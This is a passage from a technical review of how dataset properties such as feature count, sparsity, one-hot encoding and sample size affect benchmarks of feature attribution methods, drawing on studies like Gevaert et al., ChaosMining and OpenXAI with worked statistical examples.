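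Removal metrics can also fail to distinguish between explanation methods on datasets with few features. One such metric counts how many top-ranked features researchers must remove before the predicted class changes. With only two classes, a row with every feature masked has roughly an even chance of keeping its original prediction. If it does, removing features may never change the class, in which case every method gets the same score. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this is one reason the metric was worse at distinguishing methods from a random baseline on two tabular datasets with two classes than on two with more classes.

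### Eight image datasets

Gevaert and colleagues made the broadest comparison across different numbers of features, published as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024. The preprint covers 14 attribution methods and 8 image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. The journal version adds three methods and replaces the Wilcoxon tests with paired t-tests, corrected for the number of comparisons.

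| Datasets | Input values per image | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 784 | Two convolutional layers and one hidden layer |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 3,072 | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | 150,528 | ResNet18 |

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, most methods beat random attributions on nearly every metric. On the datasets with larger images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three datasets of large photographs), methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP, did well on some metrics, while methods that produce fine-grained maps, such as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, did well on others.

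Results differed even between datasets with the same number of features and the same type of network. FashionMNIST has images of clothing in the same format as MNIST, but several methods, including SmoothGrad and the Grad-CAM family, did significantly worse than the rest on it. On SVHN, which has photos of house numbers, several methods beat random on every metric, unlike on the two CIFAR datasets, whose images are the same size.

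The clearest reversal is between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several reference images and so needs much more computation. DeepLIFT gave the better explanation on a majority of MNIST images for almost all metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP gave the better explanation on 60 to 80 per cent of images for most metrics. With 256 images, even 60 per cent is more than three standard errors above an even split, so the ImageNet result is unlikely to be due to which images Gevaert and colleagues sampled, though it comes from only one network.

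A benchmark that used only MNIST would also have missed a failed sanity check. XRAI, a method that scores regions of an image, passed the parameter randomisation test on MNIST, where its inventors had tested it, but failed it on other datasets.

### More features and consistent rankings

Judging by how consistently metrics rank explanation methods, extra features may not always make a dataset more informative. Gevaert and colleagues found that most metrics ranked the methods most consistently on the two datasets with the smallest images. There was no clear pattern between the datasets with medium and large images, so consistency did not simply fall as images grew.

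This is consistent with the arithmetic of chance agreement, because adding features reduces chance agreement much less when there are already many. Going from 7 to 60 features lowers the chance agreement of two top-5 lists by 63 percentage points, but going from 784 to 150,528 lowers it by only about 0.6 points, because it was already under 1 per cent. All eight image datasets have enough features that chance agreement is not a serious problem, so adding more has mostly drawbacks.

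One of these costs is noise in the metrics. Sensitivity-n removes 100 random sets of n pixels, one set at a time, and measures the correlation between the total attribution of each set and the resulting change in output. Gevaert and colleagues modified it to divide the image into segments of neighbouring pixels and remove random sets of segments. They then ran both versions 100 times on the same 256 images and calculated

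signal-to-noise ratio = μ² / σ²

where μ is the mean of the repeated scores for an image and σ is their standard deviation. Segments improved the ratio on every dataset, and most of all on the large photographs. The segmented metric also ranked methods more consistently there.

Gevaert and colleagues attribute the noise to the fact that 100 pixel sets cover a smaller share of the possible sets in larger images, since the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This explanation is doubtful because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, for example, is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. With 100 sets and a true correlation of zero, the measured correlation varies by about 0.10 between runs, whether the image has 784 pixels or 50,176.

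A weaker signal is a more likely cause. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 22 if the true correlation is 0.4, but only about 1 if it is 0.1. Removing scattered pixels from a large photograph may leave most of its content visible, so the output depends little on which pixels are removed. Removing whole segments takes out recognisable parts of the image.

### Separating the number of features from everything else

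The comparison across image datasets does not isolate the effect of the number of features. Gevaert and colleagues used a different network for each group of datasets, and photographs of everyday scenes also differ from handwritten digits in content, colour and number of classes. Any of these differences could have reversed the order of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP.

More recent results give good reason to suspect the network. Cai and colleagues (2026) tested six attribution methods on two networks trained on ImageNet. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each image, retrained the network's final layer and measured the network's accuracy. They repeated this with the highest-ranked pixels removed instead, and scored each method by the area between the two accuracy curves. A method that ranks pixels at random should score about zero.

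Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50, a convolutional network, and came second of the six. On SwinT, a transformer, it scored 3.3 and came fourth, although the images and the number of features were the same. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be nearly flat along much of the path from the reference image, or that the contributions of interacting features may cancel out. The function f = (x₁ − x₂)² shows how cancellation works. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the gradient is zero, so both features get a score of zero even though changing either one alone would change the output.

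Their experiments on smaller images also fail to show a steady effect of size.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three datasets. Scores fall sharply from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but Integrated Gradients scores about the same on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, even though STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels. Each dataset again has its own network, so the fall after MNIST may have little to do with the number of features.

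Experiments with artificial data have similar difficulties. In the main experiment of *QuadraSHAP*, adding features also adds informative ones, which makes the prediction task easier. A control experiment keeps 30 per cent of the features informative but makes each informative feature weaker as the total grows. This still does not isolate the number of features, because each total requires a new model, whose coefficients and estimation errors may also change.

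The evidence that more features help is therefore strongest for metrics that measure agreement between lists of features. The formulas for chance agreement need no experiment and hold for any model and any data, provided that the lists are random. There is no comparable formula for metrics that remove features, and the available comparisons don't settle how the number of features affects them.

### Nominal and effective dimensionality

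A dataset's nominal dimensionality is its number of columns or pixels. Its effective dimensionality is roughly the number of features that vary independently. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a photograph with 150,528 input values has far fewer independent features.

One common measure is the participation ratio. If all d features have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the effective dimensionality is

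d_eff = d / (1 + (d − 1)ρ²)

When the features are uncorrelated, d_eff equals d. For a block of four neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95, d_eff is 1.08, so the four pixels carry little more independent variation than one. The same happens in tables when several columns record nearly the same fact.

Redundant features make it hard to test explanations one feature at a time. Consider a model that outputs the brightness of the brightest pixel in a block of four equally bright ones. Its output falls only if all four are replaced with black. Deleting one pixel from each of several important blocks would therefore show no effect, while deleting whole segments would. Gevaert and colleagues similarly point out that removing single pixels from real images takes away very little information if the surrounding pixels are still there.

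Some explanations have a low effective dimensionality even when the data have many features. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet18 has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, which Grad-CAM enlarges to the size of the image. Correlations between two unrelated maps of 49 independent cells have a standard deviation of about 0.14. A researcher who treated all 50,176 pixels as independent would expect 0.004 instead, and could mistake a chance correlation for strong agreement.

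The usual random baseline has the same weakness, because it draws a separate value for each pixel and produces a finely speckled map. Coarse maps differ from it in both smoothness and faithfulness, and a metric may respond to either. Random maps as smooth as those of the tested method would be a fairer comparison. Gevaert and colleagues mention an edge detector as another, more demanding baseline, but leave the study of alternatives to future work.

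Low effective dimensionality can also make two methods seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose a table has 60 columns in six groups of ten near-copies, and two methods each choose their top five features at random from the same group. On average, they will agree on only 50 per cent of the features, although they agree completely on the group. Scoring groups instead of columns would fix this, but only for users who do not care which copy the model uses. If the model depends on only one of the ten columns, an explanation that names another is wrong about the model, however similar the columns are.

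## Sparse inputs and sparse signals

A dataset with thousands of columns may still give explanation methods little to get right or wrong. Researchers call a dataset sparse if most columns are zero in any one row, or if most columns have nothing to do with the label. They also call short explanations and models with few inputs sparse. These four properties can occur separately and affect a benchmark in different ways.

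### Four meanings of sparsity

An input is sparse when most of its values are zero, which can be true even when the signal is not sparse. For example, a film review contains only a few of the words in a large vocabulary, but almost every word in that vocabulary may slightly change a model's predicted rating.

A signal is sparse when only a few of the available features are relevant to the label. This can happen even when the input is not sparse. For example, a laboratory might measure the activity of 26,000 genes and get a non-zero value for nearly all of them, although only 20 affect the disease.

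An explanation is sparse when it gives only a few features a non-zero score. LIME users can limit the number of features in its linear model, so LIME can return a five-feature explanation of a model that uses 60.

A model is sparse when it uses only a few of the available features. A bank may restrict a scorecard to five features so that staff can check it by hand, although 40 features would help to predict default. (Researchers who look inside language models also call a unit sparse if it is active on few inputs.)

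### A document with 20 of 1,000 words

Suppose a model classifies documents by which words they contain from a vocabulary of 1,000. Each feature is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not, and one document contains 20 of the words. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference both multiply by the feature's value, so they give all 980 absent words a score of zero. DeepLIFT and Shapley values with the same reference also give these words zero, because an absent word's value equals its reference value. The plain gradient, however, can give any word a non-zero score.

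All the methods that use a zero reference therefore agree on 980 of the 1,000 scores, whatever the model has learned. They can differ only on the 20 present words, and the usual agreement metrics hide these differences. If two methods rank the present words at random, the chance agreement of their top-5 lists is 25 per cent, because both lists come from the same 20 words. The k/d formula gives only 0.5 per cent. If no present word has a score of exactly zero, their top-20 lists contain the same words.

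Rank correlation is even less useful here. When words are ranked by the size of their scores, the 980 tied words all get the same average rank. If two methods put the 20 present words in exactly opposite orders, the Spearman correlation between the methods is −1 over those 20 words but still 0.9997 over all 1,000.

A deletion test has a similar problem, because removing an absent word does nothing. In a random ranking of all 1,000 words, the first present word appears at about position 48 on average. A procedure that listed the present words in alphabetical order would therefore look much better than random without using the model. A random ranking of only the present words is a fairer baseline.

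### When an absent word matters

For example, a model might score emails for phishing by starting at 0, adding 1 if the email contains "password" and subtracting 2 if it contains "unsubscribe", which is common in legitimate newsletters. In the training data, 10 per cent of emails contain "password" and 60 per cent contain "unsubscribe". The model then scores an email that contains "password" but not "unsubscribe".

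| Word | Value | Gradient | Contribution, zero reference | Contribution, average reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| password | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| unsubscribe | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Compared with an average email, the missing "unsubscribe" contributes more to the score than the word "password" does. A zero reference compares the email with an empty one, which doesn't contain "unsubscribe" either, so the missing word gets an attribution of zero. That is correct for this comparison, but it doesn't much help an analyst who wants to know why the email stands out from ordinary mail.

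A deletion test would not reveal that a method has ignored an absent word, because the test only removes words that are present. A test that also adds words would reveal it, since adding "unsubscribe" lowers the output by 2, while removing "password" lowers it by only 1. On a text dataset where every method uses a zero reference and deletion is the only metric, a method's score does not drop when it ignores absent words.

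The effect of a zero reference also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Many standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zero stands for the average value. *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* uses such a reference, in which a row of zeros represents a person with the average value for every genetic variant. After standardisation, a word that appears in 2 per cent of documents would have a value of −0.14 in documents that lack it, so Integrated Gradients could give the absent word a small non-zero score. Two benchmarks that both report a zero reference may therefore differ in whether zero means that a feature is absent or that it has its average value.

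### One-hot columns

Tables can have sparse rows too, usually because they contain categories. A neural network needs numbers, so researchers often replace a categorical feature such as housing with one column for each possible value (own, rent or live free). An applicant who rents has a 1 in the "rent" column and a 0 in the other two. This one-hot encoding turns German Credit's 20 features into 60 columns.

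Each of the 20 original features has at most one non-zero column per applicant, so at least 40 of the 60 columns are zero in every row. Methods that use zero as the reference necessarily agree on those 40, just as they agree on absent words. If the top five columns for two such methods were drawn at random from the other 20, they would overlap by 25 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent if they were drawn from all 60.

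One-hot encoding also makes it easy to create impossible rows. A category with five values becomes five columns of zeros and ones, which have 32 combinations, but only five are valid. Three categories with 4, 5 and 10 values have 524,288 combinations, of which 200 are valid. A method or metric that changes columns independently will mostly produce impossible rows, such as applicants who both own and rent their home or have no housing status. The model's output for these rows may mean little, as with the impossible loan records that deletion can create.

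Impossible rows can affect what counts as the correct attribution. For example, a logistic regression might give the columns "own", "rent" and "live free" the coefficients 1, 2 and 0. Subtracting 2 from each coefficient and adding 2 to the model's constant leaves the prediction for every possible applicant unchanged, because exactly one of the three columns is always 1. But the coefficients are now −1, 0 and −2, so "rent" has gone from the largest in absolute value to the smallest. The two models differ only on impossible rows, where none or several of the columns are 1. A benchmark that treats coefficients like these as the correct attribution is partly scoring explanations on how the model treats applicants who cannot exist.

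Treating the category as one feature solves this. If 70 per cent of applicants own their homes, 20 per cent rent and 10 per cent live rent-free, a renter's housing columns together contribute 0.9 relative to the average applicant, with either set of coefficients. Changing all of a category's columns together also keeps the altered rows possible, at least for that category.

### A human experiment with dense and sparse data

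In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether attributions help people recognise the better of two models. They recruited 796 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In each of ten trials, a participant saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of an Airbnb listing, and chose the model that seemed likely to be more accurate. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so they knew the New York model was the right answer.

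Each participant saw one type of explanation. Some saw the weights of a linear model, either ridge regression or the lasso, which sets many weights to zero. Others saw SHAP scores, and a control group saw random scores. The dense variant of the data had 19 numeric features, all with values. The sparse variant added two continuous features and six one-hot encoded categories.

| Explanation | Correct choices, dense | Correct choices, sparse |
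|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Participants who saw random scores, which contain no information, improved by 11 points, so SHAP's rise of 17 points may not mean that it is especially helpful on sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that the participants who saw random scores chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones. They describe this as speculation that needs its own experiment.

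SHAP's advantage over the random scores grew from 3.1 points to 9.3. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each gave roughly 1,000 answers, and this growth is about two standard errors. The uncertainty is larger than that suggests because all the answers came from only ten listings. Ridge regression fell from 5.6 points above the random scores to 13.5 below, a change that is much harder to attribute to chance.

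The ridge result is also a reason not to use human choices to measure faithfulness. In that condition the explanation was the model itself, yet on the sparse data people chose worse with it than with random scores. The experiment cannot show that zeros in the data caused any of these changes, because the sparse variant also had more features and needed different models.

### Finding 20 genes among 26,000

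Sparse signals can test whether an explanation leaves out features that do not matter, which small tables rarely can. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* points out that academic tabular benchmarks often contain small sets of curated features, while data scientists usually collect as many features as they can.

When researchers know which features are relevant, they can score the top k features of an explanation in two ways:

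precision = relevant features in the top k / k

recall = relevant features in the top k / all relevant features

Suppose 20 of 26,000 genes are relevant and a method's top 2 per cent, which is 520 genes, includes 8 of them. Recall is 40 per cent and precision is 1.5 per cent. Precision is low mostly because the list is long, since even a perfect method could reach only 3.8 per cent. A random list of 520 genes would contain 0.4 relevant genes on average, so the method found 20 times as many as expected by chance. Fewer than one in 100 million random lists would include 8 or more.

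Accuracy is uninformative when very few features are relevant. If only 20 of 26,000 genes are relevant, a method that labels every gene irrelevant is correct for about 99.9 per cent of them. Some benchmarks instead score the k top-ranked features and set k to the number of relevant features, which makes precision and recall equal and allows a perfect method to score 100 per cent. This standard is demanding when the signal is sparse, because a relevant gene ranked 21st out of 26,000 counts as a complete miss.

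### Planted signals in genetic data

In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated data at this scale, with 26,000 features for gene expression and 350,000 for SNPs, which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Either 20, 100 or 500 features affected the outcome, and the samples had 1,000 or 5,000 rows. The effects took seven forms, including linear, exponential and interacting ones. The researchers measured recall in the top 0.1 to 2 per cent of features, and in some settings up to 10 per cent.

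The highest recall and precision a method can reach depend on the number of relevant features and the length of the list. With 500 relevant genes, the top 0.1 per cent is a list of 26, so recall cannot exceed 5.2 per cent. With 20 relevant genes, the same list could contain all of them. For SNPs, the top 2 per cent is a list of 7,000, so a method that found all 20 relevant SNPs would have a precision of 0.3 per cent.

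Meng and colleagues left LIME, feature ablation and occlusion out of the simulated SNP tests because the computation was infeasible. Ablation replaces one feature at a time, so explaining the model's predictions for 1,000 people would take 350 million model outputs.

Two methods that select features while the network trains, EAR-FS and GRACES, performed best overall. Classical methods remained competitive when the signal was sparse and close to linear. *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection* concludes that attribution methods are more useful for interpreting and auditing a model than for selecting features. That conclusion is sensible, but the attributions may still have been faithful to the network, which may not have learned to use the planted features.

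Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, planted their signals in real data instead. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million SNPs, using records of about 300,000 people from the UK Biobank. They added 400 artificial SNPs built to correlate with height, 100 for each of four types of effect, and measured what share of the artificial SNPs reached the top of each method's ranking.

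Researchers can use planted features to measure recall directly, but not precision, because many of the real SNPs also affect height and nobody has a complete list of those that do. Reynolds and Pan therefore trained another network with an equal number of decoy SNPs, which had realistic values but no connection to height, and estimated precision from how the decoys ranked. Adding SmoothGrad's noise averaging to the methods raised recall at the top 1 per cent by about 0.16, or 64 of the 400 planted SNPs, and raised precision by about 0.06. The plain gradient had the best combined score for recall, precision and stability.

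### When the network has not found the signal

Low recall can result from either a poor explanation or a poor model. *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2024) provides the clearest example. Each of its artificial datasets has 1,000 rows. In four of them, two to six features determine the label, and irrelevant features bring the total to as many as 2,048.

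In the RING dataset, the label is positive if the first two features, plotted as a point, fall inside a ring. In XOR, it is positive if exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5. RING+XOR has four relevant features and a positive label if either condition holds, and RING+XOR+SUM adds two features whose sum also affects the label. For a dataset with k relevant features, the score is the percentage of them ranked in the top k, averaged over all the dataset sizes.

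| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 30.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 | 53.6 |
| Input times gradient | 34.1 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.7 |
| Random forest importance | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| TreeSHAP on the same forest | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| Random ranking (calculated) | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

The random scores are high because the averages include very small datasets. The smallest RING dataset has only the two relevant features, so every ranking scores 100 per cent. A method that was perfect with 2, 4 and 8 features and ranked features at random at all eight larger sizes would average 29.5 per cent, close to the attribution methods' scores.

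With more than 32 features, the networks predicted the RING labels little better than chance, so those methods can't be blamed for failing to find a ring the networks hadn't learned. The random forest found the right features, and TreeSHAP's explanations of it scored 100 per cent. Passemiers and colleagues also trained a network on irrelevant features alone. It needed only 64 of them to fit all 1,000 labels, so a faithful explanation of that network would have to attribute its predictions to irrelevant features.

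The benchmark also separates the attribution methods poorly. On each of these four datasets, the ten methods that explain the neural network score within five points of each other. Comparing the two forest methods on XOR is more informative, since they explain the same forest and score 54.5 and 40.2. Even this comparison is limited, because a forest that has learned XOR badly may depend on other features.

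A fifth dataset adds features that correlate with the label without causing it. The attribution methods found about one of its seven causal features, and TreeSHAP found two. This tests causal discovery, and an explanation can be faithful to an ordinary predictive model without identifying the causal features.

Passemiers and colleagues also trained a new random forest on each method's top features in 11 existing datasets and measured how well it predicted. Scores ranged from 0.606 to 0.965 on MADELON, which has 20 relevant features, but were all 0.994 or 0.995 on GISETTE, which has 3,500. When thousands of features are relevant, many different selections contain enough information to predict well, so MADELON separates the methods far better. Because the test uses a random forest, it may favour features that a random forest chose.

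### Why the gradient does well in ChaosMining

*ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024) gave its networks more data to learn from. It used 15 formulas with between one and ten relevant features, added 100 irrelevant features to each and generated 10,000 rows. It then compared the gradient, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation by taking as many top-ranked features as the formula had relevant ones and measuring the share that were relevant. A random ranking would average 1 per cent for the formulas with one relevant feature and 9 per cent for the formula with ten.

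The gradient consistently did best. Much of this result may be due to the other methods using a zero reference when the features varied around zero. Suppose a network has a slope of 1 on the relevant feature and a slope of 0.1, learned by accident, on each of 100 irrelevant ones. If the features are independent and normally distributed around zero, the gradient ranks the relevant feature first in every row. Input times gradient ranks an irrelevant feature first in about 22 per cent of rows, because the relevant feature's value is sometimes close to zero. The relevant feature contributes little in those rows, so the method is correct about contributions but is scored as wrong against an answer key that lists the features in the formula.

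The same mechanism may have helped the gradient in the height study. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the reference value. If 98 per cent of people have the most common genotype for some SNP, Integrated Gradients gives that SNP a score of exactly zero for all of them, which lowers the SNP's average score. The gradient can give the SNP a non-zero score for everyone.

A different measure in *ChaosMining* supports this reading. Shi and colleagues used the formulas to calculate the true gradient, ablation effect and integrated gradient, then compared each method's scores for the trained network with the corresponding true values. Integrated Gradients was the most accurate and the gradient the least, even though the gradient was the best of the methods here at separating relevant features from irrelevant ones.

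The image part of the benchmark pastes a 32 by 32 pixel photograph into a 224 by 224 background, so 2 per cent of the pixels are relevant. The score is the overlap between the pasted photograph and a rectangle drawn around the pixels the method ranks highest. Two of the eight networks never learned the task, and every method scored about 0.02 or less on them, which is what a rectangle around the whole image would score. The scores for ResNet18 with photographs of flowers as backgrounds were:

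| Position of the small photograph | Gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the centre | 0.745 | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.825 |
| Random | 0.637 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.381 |

Feature ablation ranks first when the small photograph is centred and last when its position is random, probably because of how the researchers divided the image. They removed it in 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A centred photograph starts at pixel 96 in each direction, as does the central patch, so one patch covers it exactly. A randomly placed photograph usually overlaps four patches. Ablation's lead on the centred images may therefore reflect the grid more than the method.

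### Metrics that reward short explanations

Some benchmarks give credit for sparse explanations, on the grounds that people find them easier to read. A common measure is the Gini index, which *NoiseGrad* (2021) includes among its four measures of explanation quality. Sort the sizes of the d scores from smallest to largest, as a₁ to a_d, and let A be their sum. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σ (aᵢ/A) × (d − i + 0.5)/d

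The index is 0 when all features have equal scores and 1 − 1/d when only one feature has a non-zero score. If an explanation has K non-zero scores, the index is at least 1 − K/d, and it equals this minimum when those K scores are all equal.

LIME with a limit of five features therefore has a Gini index of at least 0.917 on any dataset with 60 columns, whatever the model depends on. A list of five columns drawn at random also scores at least 0.917. Suppose the model adds up ten features, each of which contributes 1. The correct attribution has a Gini index of 0, while LIME with a limit of two features scores at least 0.8 because it leaves out eight of the ten. Even if the model used only two features equally, the correct attribution would score 0.8 and could at best tie with LIME, when LIME gives its two features equal scores.

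Sparse inputs produce the same advantage even with no limit on length. For the document that contains 20 of the 1,000 words, every method with a zero reference has a Gini index of at least 0.98, because 980 of its scores are zero. The gradient doesn't have this advantage. In both cases the winner was almost certain before the model was examined, so winning is almost no evidence of faithfulness (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

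Comparing explanations of equal length removes this advantage. Researchers can cut every explanation to its top five features and test how much the model depends on them. The number of non-zero scores is useful evidence when researchers know how many features the model uses. If a model uses exactly five of 60 features, an explanation with 30 non-zero scores is wrong about at least 25 of them.

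## The size of a dataset and the number of datasets

A benchmark uses some rows of a dataset to train the model and others as the examples that researchers explain and score. "More data" can therefore mean more training rows, more explained rows or more datasets, and each reduces a different uncertainty. These three numbers differ widely in Agarwal and colleagues' OpenXAI.

| Size | In OpenXAI | What a larger number makes more certain |
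|---|---|---|
| Training rows | About 7,900 for HELOC | That a model trained on other rows would rely on the same features |
| Explained rows | 1,000 for HELOC | That other rows from the same source would give the same average score |
| Datasets | 8 | That the result would hold on a new dataset |

None of these reduces the sampling noise in LIME and most versions of SHAP. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that rerunning such a method can change which features rank highest.

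### Equally accurate models that use different features

Suppose an outcome equals 1.0 times one feature plus 0.8 times another, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If we fit a linear regression to N rows, the difference between the two estimated coefficients has a standard deviation of about

√(2 / (N(1 − 0.9)))

With 50 rows, the standard error of the estimated difference between the two coefficients is 0.63, about three times the true difference of 0.2, so about 38 per cent of the fitted models rank the weaker feature first. The models still predict well, since estimating two coefficients from 50 rows raises the average squared error by only about 4 per cent. The increase is small because an error in one coefficient largely cancels an error in the other. With 5,000 rows, fewer than one model in 1,000 gets the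 order wrong.

A faithful attribution shows the order that each model uses, so it changes when the model changes. Instability under retraining is therefore not a fault in the explanation method, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from one model.

If the two true coefficients were equal, extra rows would never settle their order. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies these reversals between correlated features. It compares importance methods on 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset, and finds that pairs of features that often changed order under one method tended to do so under another. The paper concludes that correlation between features drives the instability, not the attribution algorithm. But the methods' correlation in how often pairs changed order was only 0.471, so the algorithm could also matter considerably.

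The problem is worst when there are more features than rows, because many different linear models can fit every training label exactly. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) included such data in their study of stability, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* They randomly split each dataset into training and test rows 100 times, retrained the models each time and compared the ten highest-ranked features. They measured similarity by average overlap, which is top-k agreement averaged over k = 1 to 10.

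On several datasets, models with similar accuracy had very different stability, and higher accuracy was not associated with more stable rankings. Most methods were less stable on datasets with many features. But ridge logistic regression had a stability score of 0.806 on PANCAN, which has 761 rows and 13,244 features, and 0.224 on DNase, which also has more features than rows. The ratio of rows to features therefore does not predict stability well on its own. All these scores may also be too high, since random splits of one dataset share many of their training rows.

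The type of model matters as well. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features for 190 pairs of models that differ in their random seed. It measures the overlap of the top five features by Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that share four features score 0.67, and two that share two score 0.25. The average was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.38 for a neural network.

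A small training set doesn't always produce unstable explanations. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) reports that feature importance varied little between models trained on different random sets of 30 rows, particularly for the most important features. A strong signal and a simple model can make up for having few rows.

### Selecting the same features again

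Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) tested this kind of stability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* for two methods that apply Shapley's averaging to a whole dataset instead of one row. Shapley effects credit each feature for its part in the model's output, and SAGE credits it for its part in the model's performance. They used four synthetic datasets with two classes and known relevant features. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, sampling rows at random with replacement, and selected as many top features as there were relevant ones.

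They measure the amount of data by the number of events per variable, the number of rows in the smaller class divided by the number of features. Their stability score is 1 if every sample leads to the same selected features, and averages 0 if features are selected at random. When all the lists of selected features have the same length, the score equals the chance-corrected agreement between two lists, averaged over all pairs of samples.

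| Model | Features | Events per variable | Shapley effects | SAGE | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | Greedy 0.88, best subset 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 14 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Greedy 0.67, best subset 0.94 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 10 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | SHAP 0.73 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 10 | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | SHAP 0.69 |

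Shapley effects and SAGE became more stable with more events per variable. Selection by average SHAP scores became less stable, as did greedy selection, which chooses features one step at a time.

Feature selections could be stable and still wrong. With XGBoost and 100 events per variable, the methods very rarely or never selected all the relevant features, even though the stability scores were above 0.7 and the models separated the two classes perfectly on test data. With 200 events per variable, Shapley effects and SAGE selected all the relevant features most of the time, but SHAP rarely did.

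Wallsberger and colleagues conclude that both methods can be valid and reliable when there are enough events per variable for the model. The results fit that conclusion, but they provide less evidence about the number of rows than they seem to, because the datasets for logistic regression differ in their number of features and those for XGBoost differ in class balance. Adding rows to get the same increase in events per variable might have had a different effect.

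This measure is still useful as a warning about OpenXAI's German Credit data. With about 800 training rows and 60 columns, the data would have 6.7 events per column if the classes were balanced, and fewer otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues trained only one neural network on these rows, so it is unknown how much its results would change with another training set.

### How many rows to explain

A feature ranking can change with the rows being explained, even when the model stays the same. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) trained one XGBoost model to predict bicycle rentals, then ranked its features by average absolute SHAP score in each of 1,000 samples of 50 rows. One ranking appeared in 69.4 per cent of samples, and the same ranking with "working day" and "month" swapped appeared in 29.1 per cent.

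To address this, they test every pair of features for a difference in average importance, correct for the number of tests, and report a range of possible ranks for each feature. With 1,000 explained rows instead of 50, the ranges for the bicycle model became much clearer. But adding rows could not show whether a newly trained model would rank the features the same way.

In a separate experiment on the COMPAS criminal records, Neuhof and Benjamini trained random forests on different samples of 3,000 rows and scored them all on the same 600 rows. The forests had almost the same training accuracy, 0.883 ± 0.005, but the feature ranks were still uncertain with ten forests. Averaging over 40 forests gives a better estimate of how a typical forest ranks the features, but not of how any particular forest does.

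### Averaging over rows and datasets

A benchmark that compares two explanation methods can record the difference between their scores on every row. Let s_R be the standard deviation of this difference between rows of the same dataset, and s_D the standard deviation of its true average between datasets. For m datasets with n explained rows each, the mean difference has a variance of

variance = s_D²/m + s_R²/(mn)

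Explaining more rows reduces only the part that contains s_R, while adding datasets reduces both. The formula assumes that the datasets are independent draws from the kind of data we care about, so datasets that resemble one another provide less information.

If s_D = 0.10 and s_R = 0.30, one dataset of 1,000 rows gives a standard error of 0.30/√1000, or 0.009, for a claim about that dataset. For a claim about datasets in general, the standard error is about 0.10, more than ten times as large. The table gives the standard error for claims about datasets in general.

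| Datasets | Explained rows in each | Total rows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.036 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.012 |

With eight datasets, explaining ten times as many rows barely helps. The variance from rows equals the variance from datasets when n = s_R²/s_D², which here is only nine rows per dataset. If the datasets differed much less, with s_D = 0.01, the two variances would be equal at 900 rows, and it would be worth explaining more rows.

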